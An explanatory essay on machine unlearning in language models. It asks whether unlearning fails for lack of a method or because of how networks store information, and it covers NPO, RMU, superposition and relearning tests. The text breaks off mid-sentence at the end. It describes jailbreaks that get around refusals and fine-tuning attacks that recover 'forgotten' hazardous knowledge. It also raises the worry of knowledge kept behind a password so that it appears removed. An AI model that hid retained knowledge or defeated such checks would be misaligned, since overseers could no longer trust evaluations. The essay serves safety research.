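# Why machine unlearning fails: a missing technique or a limit of how neural networks store information

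## What unlearning tries to do and how networks store information

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove chosen information from a trained neural network without retraining it from scratch. Much of the work now concerns large language models, the networks behind chatbots, which absorb personal data, copyrighted text and hazardous technical detail from their training text. Existing methods change what these models write, but it is much less clear that they change what the models store, because researchers have repeatedly recovered facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed. One explanation is that nobody has yet found a good enough method. The other is that networks store information in such a shared and overlapping form that deleting one piece without affecting others is close to impossible.

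### Weights, activations and training

A language model is a neural network that takes in text as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network combines those numbers using a large table of other numbers, called weights or parameters, and passes a new list to the next layer. After the last layer, the model gives a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, so whatever the model keeps from its training is in the weights. The intermediate lists, called activations, are what the weights produce for a particular prompt.

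Training sets the model's weights. For each stretch of text, the training program computes a loss, which is small when the model gave a high probability to the actual next token. It then computes the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves every weight a little in the opposite direction. Repeating this many thousands of times on successive large batches of text is called gradient descent. Fine-tuning briefly applies the same procedure to a finished model with a smaller set of text, and most unlearning methods are a kind of fine-tuning. A sentence about the capital of Peru changes many weights slightly, and later sentences about other things change the same weights again, so no step stores the fact in a location of its own.

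### Why anyone wants removal

Some of the demand for unlearning is legal. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have personal data erased in certain circumstances, and *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review of the field, treats that right as one of the field's main drivers. Copyright disputes add to the demand. The New York Times, for example, sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training. It is still unclear what the law requires. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI 15 million euros in 2024, but that a court later overturned the decision.

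The motive for unlearning closest to AI safety is removing dangerous knowledge. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find prompts ("jailbreaks") that get around the refusals. A jailbroken model that lacked the knowledge would be of little use to an attacker. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) made this argument in *The WMDP Benchmark* and published 3,668 multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. A good unlearning method should reduce a model's score on such questions to chance without changing its other scores.

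The obvious remedy is to delete the offending text and retrain the model, but with billions of weights, this costs far too much to repeat for every request. A workaround called SISA training splits the training data into parts and saves intermediate copies of the model, so that a deletion requires redoing only some of the training. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of work up to mid-2026, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) judge SISA's overhead prohibitive at the size of current language models. Even if retraining were affordable, it might not be clear which documents to leave out, because, as Xu and colleagues point out, a fact or an ability may derive from records that nobody can identify.

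### What has to go, and what counts as gone

In practice, an unlearning request becomes a forget set, with examples of what the model should lose, and a retain set, with examples of what it should keep. Any wanted knowledge or ability the model also loses is called collateral damage.

The target can be a single fact, such as someone's address or an author's place of birth. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, tests this with 200 invented authors, each described in 20 questions and answers. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 and then try to make it unlearn 1, 5 or 10 per cent of them. Because no other training text mentions these authors, researchers need little compute to produce a comparison model that was never trained on the ones to be forgotten. However, the model learned these facts in a short round of fine-tuning, and facts learned from thousands of documents during its original training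 may be stored differently.

A body of knowledge is harder to unlearn. Li and colleagues wanted to remove whole domains, and they deliberately kept the benchmark questions out of the unlearning process because a useful method has to generalise from limited samples to everything of the same kind. Someone must also decide what to remove. Unlearning should remove knowledge of how to synthesise anthrax without removing knowledge of how to culture yeast, and much of ordinary microbiology lies between the two. A skill, such as writing working exploit code or operating a particular tool, does not consist of statements, so a forget set can only contain examples of its use.

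There are also three standards of success, and much confusion comes from sliding between them.

The weakest goal of unlearning is that the model no longer outputs the material. Suppressing the knowledge is enough to meet this goal, even if the weights still hold it. A model that answers "I don't know" to every question would also meet it.

A stricter standard is true removal, which requires that the weights no longer contain the material. Investigators cannot establish this by questioning the model, so they need other methods. In a relearning test, for instance, they fine-tune the unlearned model on some of the forgotten material and measure how fast the knowledge returns.

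The last is retrain equivalence: the unlearned model must behave like one retrained on the retained data only. The strict form takes account of the randomness in training. If $A$ is the training procedure, $D$ the full data, $F$ the forget set and $U$ the unlearning procedure, then exact unlearning requires

$$U\big(A(D),F\big)\;\overset{d}{=}\;A(D\setminus F),$$

where the sign in the middle means that the two sides have the same probability distribution over possible models. A model trained from scratch without the unwanted material, here called a filtered model, is the natural yardstick, though a theorem limits how far methods working from the forget set alone can reach it.

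A model can meet either of the last two standards without meeting the other. A network damaged until it outputs gibberish may well contain nothing of the forget set, but it is nothing like a filtered model. Conversely, a filtered model may infer a "forgotten" fact from the remaining training data, so a model could meet retrain equivalence and still give the answer.

Shankar and colleagues suggest that suppression is enough for verbatim copying of protected text, because the complainant sees only outputs, but that hazardous knowledge requires equivalence with a retrained model, because an attacker may have the weights. None of the method families they survey achieves that equivalence. Benchmark scores can hide this gap. TOFU's "forget quality" is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the outputs of the unlearned and retrained models, and researchers count anything above 0.05 as meaningful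 forgetting. A value above 0.05 means that the test did not detect a difference between the two models on a limited set of questions. This does not establish exact unlearning, which, as Xu and colleagues stress, concerns the distribution of the weights themselves.

### Four common methods and what they change

Here $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ assigns to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, $R$ is the retain set, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over examples. Ordinary training minimises the average of $-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$.

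Gradient ascent turns training around and raises that loss on the forget set. As a quantity to minimise, it reads

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{F}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

Fine-tuning on this loss shifts whichever weights most affect the unwanted answers until those answers become improbable. Nothing in the loss stops the process there, because the logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows with a simple classifier that the push on the score of an unwanted answer is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that answer. This factor rises from 0.1 when the probability is 0.9 to 0.999 when the probability has dropped to 0.001. Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on answers the model has almost stopped giving, and the weights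 keep changing at a steady pace. Zhang and colleagues call the outcome catastrophic collapse. When they used gradient ascent to remove 1 per cent of the TOFU authors, the match with the retrained model was best at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply.

The idea behind gradient ascent is also doubtful. Shankar and colleagues conclude that it starts a new path from the finished model rather than retracing the path that training took, and that it leaves most of the internal representations unchanged. In its plain form, gradient ascent is the simplest case of local unlearning, which uses only gradients computed on the forget set.

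Gradient difference adds a counterweight:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GD}}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GA}}+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

The added term is ordinary training on the retain set, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. A common variant instead penalises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's output probabilities on the retain set and those of the original model. In both versions, training still makes the forget answers improbable, while the retain term counteracts changes that spoil the retained answers. If one of the two gradients is much larger, it dominates the update. Shankar and colleagues describe a variant that scales both gradients to the same length before subtracting, which kept 40 per cent more general ability on TOFU than standard gradient difference did. The retain term also protects only knowledge that resembles something in the retain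 set.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) deals with the missing brake. It comes from a technique for training models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Zhang and colleagues dropped the preferred half and treated the forget set as a pile of rejected answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{F}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

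Here $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the probability under the original model, kept frozen for comparison, and $\beta$ is a positive setting. The gradient turns out to be that of gradient ascent, multiplied for each example by a weight

$$w=\frac{2\,p_\theta^{\beta}}{p_\theta^{\beta}+p_{\mathrm{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

The two probabilities are equal at first, so $w$ is 1 and NPO starts out identical to gradient ascent. With $\beta=1$, $w$ falls to about 0.02 by the time an answer has a hundredth of its original probability, and NPO almost stops pushing the probability down. As $\beta$ approaches zero, this slowing disappears and NPO reduces to gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple logistic model, the distance the parameters move grows with the logarithm of the number of steps under NPO, but in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent.

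The gain in practice was large. When forgetting 10 per cent of the TOFU authors in the open model Llama-2-7B-chat, NPO with a retain term was the only method to pass the 0.05 threshold while largely preserving general ability. With its terms reweighted, it did the same for 50 and 90 per cent. Strengthening the retain term also improved forgetting, up to a point, which surprised Zhang and colleagues. They guess that the retain term preserves sentence patterns, so the model produces fluent sentences with the wrong names, much as a model never trained on the author would.

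NPO's brake is a problem for removal, however, because it depends only on output probabilities. Once the answer has become improbable, training stops pushing on the weights, even if the weights still hold the information. Shankar and colleagues add that because probabilities must sum to one, whatever probability NPO takes from one wording goes to others, including paraphrases of the forbidden answer.

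RMU, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, works inside the network. Li and colleagues introduced it alongside their benchmark. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the activations at one chosen layer and $h_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)$ those of the original model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RMU}}=\mathbb{E}_{F}\,\lVert h_\theta(x)-c\,u\rVert^2+\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{R}\,\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\rVert^2.$$

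The vector $u$ is a random direction of length one, fixed before fine-tuning starts, $c$ sets how far to push in that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the retain term. The chosen layer learns to keep its output on harmless text about the same as before. On hazardous text, it learns to output nearly the same meaningless signal every time, which leaves the layers above without usable input. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024) showed mathematically in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* that this lowers the model's confidence in its tokens, so its answers are wrong or nonsensical.

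Li and colleagues measured a strong effect with Contrastive Unlearn Tuning, a forerunner of RMU that pushed activations along a direction computed from "novice" and "expert" prompts. It lowered the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr-7B's score on the biosecurity questions from 65.5 to 29.3 per cent, where guessing gives 25, and its score on a broad test of general knowledge only from 58.5 to 57.0. But the fine-tuning changed weights in just three layers, the chosen one and the two before it. Ren and colleagues accordingly class RMU as a method that aims at suppression. They class gradient ascent and NPO as methods that aim at removal, but doubt that they achieve it.

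### Spread out, superposed, entangled

Surveys commonly say that unlearning is difficult because a language model's knowledge is distributed and entangled across its parameters. Distribution and entanglement are separate properties, with quite different consequences for deletion.

Distributed storage means that one piece of knowledge is spread over many parameters, each of which also serves other knowledge. For example, a layer with two neurons (entries in its list of activations) might need to record whether a text is in French ($a$) and whether it mentions a dog ($b$). Each neuron could record one feature, or the network could rotate this arrangement by 45 degrees, so that one neuron holds $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and the other $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. Both neurons then respond to both features, so switching off the second to remove the dog feature leaves a mix of the two features in the first.

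Still, the two features lie at right angles, and reversing the rotation separates them without loss. An editor who knows the dog feature's direction can subtract it without affecting the French feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use the rotated case to show that a neuron's response to several features does not prove that the features overlap. Unlearning may therefore be able to remove knowledge spread across neurons without damaging other knowledge. This requires good localisation, which means finding the parameters that hold or retrieve a given piece of knowledge, and inspecting neurons one at a time will not achieve that.

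Superposition is a stronger condition. A space of $m$ dimensions can contain at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another, so if a network represents more than $m$ features, some of their directions have to overlap (*Emergent phases of superposition*, 2026). The general idea that networks spread their representations goes back to the 1960s. The modern account comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks and found that they pack in extra features when those features are sparse, meaning each occurs in only a few inputs. Overlap does little harm if the overlapping features rarely occur together.

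Shi and colleagues represent three features in two dimensions by placing their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first feature is present, with strength 1, then reading along the three directions gives 1, −½ and −½. A standard network component sets the negative values to zero, which leaves the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. If all three features are present equally, they cancel, and the result is the same as if none were present.

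Deleting the first feature means removing everything that lies along its direction, which leaves the other two pointing in opposite directions. Each can still be read by itself, at three quarters of its former strength, but when both occur together they cancel out. Before the deletion, each came through at half strength when both occurred. Deletion is therefore possible under superposition, but it can damage features unrelated in meaning to the target. Further training could repair some of this damage, since a plane has room for two features at right angles.

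Superposition also makes it harder to check whether knowledge remains after unlearning. Investigators often use a linear probe, a simple model trained to extract information from activations using weighted sums. Li and colleagues found that such probes did barely better than chance on their unlearned models and took this as a sign that the method did more than hide the knowledge. But Shi and colleagues give an example showing that a probe can also score poorly because it is too simple. In their example, two features share a single dimension, one stored as +1 and the other as −1. If each occurs independently in 1 per cent of inputs, a probe that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 99 per cent of the variation in each feature. The best linear probe recovers half, however rare the features are.

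These are toy cases in which the researchers chose the features. Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model, and the methods for estimating one rest on their own assumptions. One popular family of methods breaks activations down into sparse combinations of readable features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) cautions that the success of these methods may be weaker evidence for superposition than it appears.

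Entanglement is the degree to which two bodies of knowledge share representations, pathways or parameters. Superposition can cause it by forcing unrelated subjects to share representational space, and overlap in content can cause it even without superposition. For example, a network might store the feature "how viruses replicate" in a direction at right angles to all others, and use it to answer questions about both vaccines and weapons. Deleting that feature would damage the network's knowledge of both subjects.

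The unlearned models of Li and colleagues may contain a case of this. Their scores held up in college biology and college computer science but fell sharply in virology and computer security, the subjects nearest to what the method was meant to remove. Entanglement in the network could explain these losses, but so could the retain set. It consisted of general text from Wikipedia, which, as Li and colleagues note, did not specify exactly which knowledge to keep. We can't tell from the scores alone whether including ordinary virology in the retain set would have preserved that subject, or whether it would have been lost anyway because it rests on the same features as the hazardous material.

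## The two explanations and what each predicts

The losses that Li and colleagues saw in virology and computer security fit both explanations of why unlearning fails. We can't use a result like this to choose between the explanations until each makes predictions precise enough to test.

Both explanations need a definition of removal. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define it by asking what would change if the fact were different. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. Suppose the true year were 1949 and the training documents gave that year instead. Removal has succeeded if the weights after unlearning would be no different in that world, apart from the randomness of training. With $Y$ for the answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning procedure, the condition is

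$$I\big(U(\theta),Y\big)=0.$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much the weights reveal about the answer. If both years were equally likely beforehand, $I$ is one bit when the year can be determined from the weights and zero when both years are still equally likely given the weights. $I$ includes information that no existing method can extract, so a failed attempt to extract a fact does not prove that the information is gone.

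### The case for a missing technique

Fabien Roger made the optimistic case in *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024), a post that accompanied the paper. He saw no reason to think removing information was impossible, and he described several approaches that might achieve it. However, none of the methods that he and Aghyad Deeb tested removed much of what the models had learned in their original training, and he thought these methods were closer to teaching a model to refuse.

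One approach is to train the model on false information. Developers would add convincing errors to documents on the unwanted topic, then fine-tune the model on them. If the errors are good enough, the model can't distinguish true information on the topic from false, which is almost as bad as having none. For example, if a model had learned from equally convincing evidence for 1948 and 1949, its answers wouldn't reveal the right year. An advantage of this approach is that developers don't have to find where the original fact is stored. However, the simplest version failed when Deeb and Roger tried it, and Roger says people could get around a better one by cataloguing the planted errors, or by sampling many answers and checking them against an outside source. Ordinary users might also receive the false answers.

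Another approach is to reverse memorisation. Gradient descent can write a fact into the weights given the right documents, so perhaps some procedure could use the same documents to remove it. Roger has no particular procedure in mind, but he expects mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside networks, to supply one eventually. This is a hope about future research, so it is weak evidence.

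Roger's remaining suggestion is to replace unlearning with filtering the training data, so that the information never enters the weights. A large model may still guess the forbidden facts from what the filter lets through, and a stricter filter may harm related abilities. Developers would also have to get the filter right on their first large training run, because trials on smaller models are only partly informative. A successful filtered model would prove that a network can have the wanted abilities without the unwanted information, but it would not show whether anyone can turn an existing network into one.

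Roger extends his argument from facts to most skills, because skills depend on knowledge. Writing Python requires knowing its syntax, and writing recursive functions (functions that call themselves) requires knowing patterns that he thought the models of 2024 could not work out from scratch. If a technique could remove facts, it could remove the syntax and the patterns too.

The missing-technique explanation also has to account for why so many methods have failed. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) hypothesizes that the leading methods add an inhibitor, a mechanism that blocks the knowledge in certain contexts. All the forgotten facts share this inhibitor, so fine-tuning on a few of them disables it and brings back the rest. If this is right, the failures are weak evidence about how networks store information, because the methods barely changed what was stored. The hypothesis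 is plausible because neither NPO's nor RMU's loss function contains a term that rewards deletion.

No number of failed methods can rule out the missing-technique explanation, because someone can always blame each failure on the method used. The explanation is therefore useful only if it predicts something about future methods.

### The case for a limit

The argument for a limit starts from the idea that representations share structure. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026) applies this idea to entities such as people. It counts two entities as superposed if their activations align beyond a threshold in at least one layer. An update that changes the representation of one entity then also shifts that of the other, which was not a target for unlearning. This use of "superposed" is looser than in Shi and colleagues' toy cases, since two chemists' activations might align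 because the chemists have a lot in common rather than because the network has too few dimensions. In either case, editing the activations for one entity also affects those for the other.

The general form of this argument is that the more structure the material to be forgotten shares with the material to be kept, the harder it should be to remove one without damaging the other. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) describes this as a long-held intuition in interpretability research. For image generators, *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (2026) formalizes the intuition as a theorem that predicts, under certain assumptions, a trade-off between robust erasure and keeping related concepts.

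A separate argument concerns the content of the knowledge. Suppose facts A and B together imply C, and a developer wants the model to lose only C. If the model keeps A and B and can reason, it can work out C. In Deeb and Roger's terms, anyone can then compute the answer from the weights, so the mutual information between the weights and C can't be zero. To remove C, the developer has to remove A or B too, or damage the model's reasoning. This would be true however the network arranged its features, even if it stored each fact separately.

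This problem has grown as the targets of unlearning have become broader. *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) points out that unlearning originally meant removing the influence of a particular data point, which researchers could define exactly. A topic such as bioweapons has no exact set of data points. Without an agreed boundary, researchers can't say whether a loss of ordinary microbiology knowledge is an unintended side effect or part of what they meant to remove.

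Some critics conclude that perfect removal is the wrong goal. In *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026) argue against using a retrained model as the standard. Their best argument is that the retrained model may itself produce unwanted output. They show an image generator, trained on openly licensed pictures, that draws SpongeBob SquarePants on request, although they say its training data contained no such image. Cooper, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) gave similar examples earlier in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. Alkhatib and colleagues also retrained an image classifier without a set of images. Its accuracy on those images fell from 84 to 33 per cent, but when it output a set of plausible labels instead of one, the set contained the right label almost as often as before.

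They also argue from the fact that a small change in the weights can produce a large change in behaviour, but this argument is weaker. In five image classifiers, flipping the signs of some first-layer weights changed the weights by at most 2 per cent but lowered accuracy by 12 to 82 percentage points. This is a good objection to methods that only bring the weights near those of a retrained model. It does not apply to the formal standard of retrain equivalence, because if the distributions of unlearned and retrained models match, any given behaviour is as likely under one as under the other.

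Alkhatib and colleagues would replace the standard with statistical guarantees on outputs. A developer would certify, for instance, that a model reveals a user's private information at most 1 per cent of the time. They acknowledge that such guarantees usually assume that test inputs resemble the inputs the model receives in use, which can fail to hold when someone deliberately probes for the forgotten material. They also want separate research on stopping attackers from reconstructing training data from the weights. For any model that an attacker can download and fine-tune, guarantees on outputs do not settle whether the information has been removed.

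### A position in between

In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) see inherent limitations in using unlearning to control what a model can do. They don't see the same limit in removing specific, identifiable data, such as one person's records, which they regard as the most viable use of unlearning.

Part of their reasoning is that knowledge typically consists of localised information, such as particular facts, whereas capabilities come from many pieces of knowledge working together and so are spread more widely across the parameters. They also argue that a model which has lost a particular route for synthesising a chemical may infer it again from the harmless chemistry it kept. They expect unlearning to be harder when the target is harder to trace to training examples. A single document is relatively straightforward to remove, general knowledge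 drawn from many documents is harder, and an ability that combines language, reasoning and subject knowledge does not come from any particular documents.

Barez and colleagues also describe harms that a single test would miss. A model that no longer understands a class of security flaw may fail to avoid it in new contexts. If unlearning requests arrive one after another, each round starts from a model that earlier rounds have degraded, so the losses add up.

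The paper is a review that argues a position, and it contains no experiment that separates storage from inference. The distinction matters because a model trained on filtered data could also rebuild the synthesis route. Rebuilding therefore limits what removal would achieve, but it provides little evidence on whether removal is possible.

Roger agrees with much of this. He thinks removing information can't stop a model from applying permitted knowledge to a forbidden purpose, since a model that can help students with hacking exercises can also help criminals with attacks. He also thinks it can't stop a model from rediscovering information or reading it in a prompt, and he expects this problem to grow as models improve. The main disagreement is about skills. Roger thinks a technique could remove most of them by removing the knowledge they need, while Barez and colleagues think skills are too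 distributed for that.

It's unclear whether facts are easier to remove than skills. A commenter on Roger's post suggested that skills are easier, because researchers have found and edited the circuit behind a skill in a few cases but have not managed to interpret the circuitry that holds large collections of arbitrary facts.

### Three strengths of the limit claim

"Networks can't truly forget" can mean at least three things, and evidence for the weakest often gets used to support the strongest.

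The strong claim is that no network could keep the wanted abilities without also holding the unwanted information. This is true when the information follows from knowledge the network keeps, as with A, B and C, but false for an arbitrary fact such as a stranger's date of birth. If the date was filtered out of a model's training data and nothing else in the data depends on it, the model's weights carry no information about it. The disputed cases involve hazardous knowledge that partly follows from ordinary science. The test for these cases is whether a model trained without the hazardous material can match an unfiltered model on everything else.

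The middle claim is that no affordable edit to an already trained network can remove the information. A suitable network without it may exist, but so much of the trained one may depend on the unwanted material that converting it costs nearly as much as starting again. The claim is limited to affordable edits because anyone with enough money and the original data can retrain from scratch. Distillation into fresh weights falls between an edit and a new training run, so whether its success would count against the middle claim depends on how much it costs.

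*Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (2026) supports part of the middle claim. It proves that an editor who has only the trained model and the forget set can't always match retraining, because training may have discarded information needed to work out what the retrained model would be. The proof doesn't apply to an editor who also has the retained data. It also concerns retrain equivalence, and an edit can remove a fact without reproducing the retrained model.

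Supporters of either explanation can accept the weak claim that today's gradient methods can't remove the information. Some of the evidence for this claim may come from methods that aim only to suppress an answer, which wouldn't be expected to delete it. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position: The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, object that researchers apply the word "unlearning" to refusal training and targeted suppression, then score the results on benchmarks that reward a model for not disclosing an answer. They would reserve the word for deleting a specified dataset so that the model is at least approximately equivalent to one retrained without that data.

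If the strong claim holds for some piece of knowledge, the middle and weak claims hold for it too, but the weaker claims don't imply the stronger ones. Even a hundred failures of gradient ascent and related methods would establish only the weak claim and provide little evidence for the middle one.

### A memory in which deletion is easy

A small invented example shows why spread-out storage isn't enough, by itself, to limit unlearning. It illustrates the logic and doesn't describe a language model.

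Suppose a table of numbers $W$ stores two facts. Each fact has a key $k$, which stands for the question, and a value $v$, which stands for the answer:

$$W=v_1k_1^{\top}+v_2k_2^{\top}.$$

The product $v_1k_1^{\top}$ is itself a table, made by multiplying each entry of the value by each entry of the key. Both keys have length one, and their overlap is $c=k_1\cdot k_2=0.6$. With $k_1=(1,0)$, $k_2=(0.6,0.8)$, $v_1=(1,0)$ and $v_2=(0,1)$, the table is

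$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.6&0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

We query $W$ by multiplying it by a key. The first key gives $v_1+0.6\,v_2$, which is the right answer plus a smaller copy of the other one, and the second key gives $v_2+0.6\,v_1$.

An editor who wants to delete fact 1 might project out its key, which means making the memory blind to the direction $k_1$:

$$W\big(I-k_1k_1^{\top}\big)=v_2\,(k_2-c\,k_1)^{\top}.$$

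Here $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every key unchanged. The edit removes $v_1$ completely, but the second key now returns only $(1-c^2)\,v_2=0.64\,v_2$, so fact 2 has lost 36 per cent of its strength. This happens because the edit sets the first column in the table of numbers to zero, and the 0.6 in that column belonged to fact 2. The editor could repair this memory by dividing everything by 0.64. In a memory with many facts, however, a fact with an overlap of 0.1 would lose 1 per cent and one with an overlap of 0.9 would lose 81 per cent, so no single correction would restore them all.

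The editor could instead subtract what fact 1 contributed:

$$W-v_1k_1^{\top}=v_2k_2^{\top}.$$

Fact 1 is gone again, but this time fact 2 keeps its full strength, even though the two facts overlap as much as before. Fact 2 also loses the faint copy of $v_1$ that used to come with it.

The harmless edit requires knowing exactly what was stored, and querying the memory doesn't reveal that. The first key returns $v_1+0.6\,v_2$, although the stored value is $v_1$. An editor who mistakes the returned value for the stored one and subtracts $(v_1+0.6\,v_2)\,k_1^{\top}$ ends up with the same damaged table that projection gives, with fact 2 at 0.64.

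An editor who also knows the second key can do better. The vector $(1,-0.75)$ is at right angles to $k_2$, so multiplying $W$ by it returns $v_1$ alone. This method needs a direction at right angles to all the other keys. Under superposition there may be none, because there are more keys than dimensions. Even then, subtraction works if the editor has a record of what was added to $W$.

None of this depends on fact 1 having its own entries in the table, because the arithmetic stays the same if we rotate the keys and values so that both facts contribute to every entry. Distributed storage alone therefore doesn't prevent deletion, and in a linear memory overlap doesn't either. Deleting one of three features in a plane did damage earlier because that edit, like projection here, removed everything along a direction.

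### How real networks differ

Subtracting a fact is safe in the linear memory because the facts' contributions simply add up. Real networks like language models lack this property because they pass such sums through nonlinear steps, for instance by setting negative values to zero. If one stored fact contributes −0.5 to a neuron and another contributes 0.3, the neuron outputs 0. Subtracting the first fact's contribution changes the output to 0.3, a value the later layers have never received on that input.

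Someone editing a real network also has only estimates of its features, and the checks on those estimates are not very demanding. Sparse autoencoders are the common tool for breaking activations down into features. Shi and colleagues report that versions whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Someone relying on such estimates could easily subtract the wrong thing.

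Theory gives some support to the missing-technique explanation, because features that a simple tool cannot read may be readable with a better one. In the models that Shi and colleagues review, a single linear reader needs a layer whose width grows almost with the square of the number of features present at once. A reader that searches for the sparsest explanation needs a width that grows only roughly in proportion to that number.

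The most serious difference is that networks compute as well as store. To answer a question about an author's birthplace, a model has to recognise the name, identify which attribute the question is about and retrieve it, and it may use the same steps for thousands of other people. If a step is shared, it contains no separate term for one fact that could be subtracted. Results about storage may also not apply to computation. Shi and colleagues report a proof that, for certain families of yes-or-no tasks, a network that computes the answers needs more width than a layer that only stores them. The limit explanation is correct only if sharing steps across facts is widespread in real models.

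### What would tell the explanations apart

If unlearning fails because we lack a way to find where facts are stored, then editing the parameters that store a fact should remove more of it and do less damage than editing arbitrary ones. If it fails because the same parameters store many facts, knowing the location should help very little. But if knowing the location didn't help, the result would be ambiguous, because the tool for finding it might have identified the wrong parameters. Researchers have tested this directly by editing the parameters where a fact appears to be stored.

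Under both explanations, crude methods can do more damage when the material to be forgotten overlaps with the material to be retained, but only a limit on how networks store information implies that every method must. Wybitul and colleagues varied how entangled the two were in the model itself and found that damage tended to rise with entanglement under each method they tried. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) found that whether facts more connected to a model's other knowledge leaked more or less after unlearning depended on the method.

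The third comparison is the relearning test, which measures how fast an unlearned model recovers the knowledge during fine-tuning, relative to a filtered model. Even a filtered model learns something from fine-tuning, so the target is its rate and not zero. If only technique is missing, better methods should bring unlearned models down towards that rate. If there is a limit, unlearned models should stay above that rate or reach it only by losing other abilities.

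In the discussion of Roger's post, one commenter imagined a method that cut out everything about Harry Potter but left a hole of the same shape, which a little fine-tuning might quickly fill. Roger replied that, if so, an attacker might be able to infer the information from the shape of the hole. He also raised the opposite worry, that a method might make the weights resistant to fine-tuning but leave the information in place behind a password, so that slow recovery would look like removal. A convincing result therefore has to hold up under several kinds of attack.

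The predictions about model size are the hardest to specify. If the limit comes from a shortage of dimensions, a wider model trained on the same data should be less crowded and easier to edit. If it comes from inference, a more capable model should be harder to edit, because it can reconstruct more from what it keeps. Comparisons between commercial models don't separate these effects, since larger models usually train on more data too. The missing-technique explanation implies only that a method that actually removes information from a small model should, with suitable adjustment, also work on a large one.

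| Question | If a technique is missing | If storage sets a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Does knowing the location help? | Yes: edits in the right place remove more and damage less. | Very little: the same parameters serve other knowledge. |
| Does damage rise with overlap under every method? | No: it rises under crude methods, and better ones weaken the link. | Yes: better methods may reduce the damage, but it still rises with overlap. |
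| Does recovery fall towards a filtered model's level as methods improve? | Yes, without a matching loss of other abilities. | No: it stalls above that level, or reaches it only with heavy collateral damage. |
| What should larger models show? | A method that removes information from small models keeps working. | With the same training data, extra width makes deletion easier if crowding is the cause; greater ability makes it harder if inference is. |

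## Testing whether unlearned facts are still in the weights

A relearning test trains the model on the forgotten material, so some of the knowledge that comes back may be newly learned. If the knowledge returns after 50 training steps, an investigator can't tell whether that is fast, because there is usually no model that lacks the knowledge to compare it with. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by fine-tuning the model on some of the forgotten facts and testing it on others.

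### The held-out fact test

The developer starts with a list of independent facts to remove. Facts are independent if someone who had all but one of them, along with the rest of the training data, couldn't realistically guess the missing one. Deeb and Roger split the list at random into two sets, T and V, and unlearn both. An attacker then gets the unlearned weights and the facts in T, and tries to recover the facts in V. In Deeb and Roger's attack, Retraining on T, the attacker fine-tunes the model on T and then asks it about V.

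Fine-tuning on T, one set of unlearned facts, can't teach the model the facts in V, the other set, because T contains no information about them. But it can undo a general suppression of facts of this kind, since both sets were unlearned in the same way. If the model then answers questions about V better than guessing would allow, the information must still have been in the weights after unlearning.

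Removal, on Deeb and Roger's definition, means $I(U(\theta),Y)=0$, a condition they apply only to questions that are practically impossible to guess. Nobody can compute this mutual information directly for a language model, but accuracy on V puts a floor under it. They make this point informally, and a standard result called Fano's inequality makes it exact. If each question has four answers that were equally likely beforehand, and the attacker gets a fraction $a$ of the questions right, then the weights hold on average at least

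$$2-H(a)-(1-a)\log_2 3,\qquad H(a)=-a\log_2 a-(1-a)\log_2(1-a)$$

bits per question. An accuracy of 0.66 implies at least 0.54 of the 2 bits needed to specify an answer. An accuracy of 0.25 gives a floor of zero, which a stronger attack might raise.

This is why Deeb and Roger describe the developer's goal as a contest with the best possible attacker:

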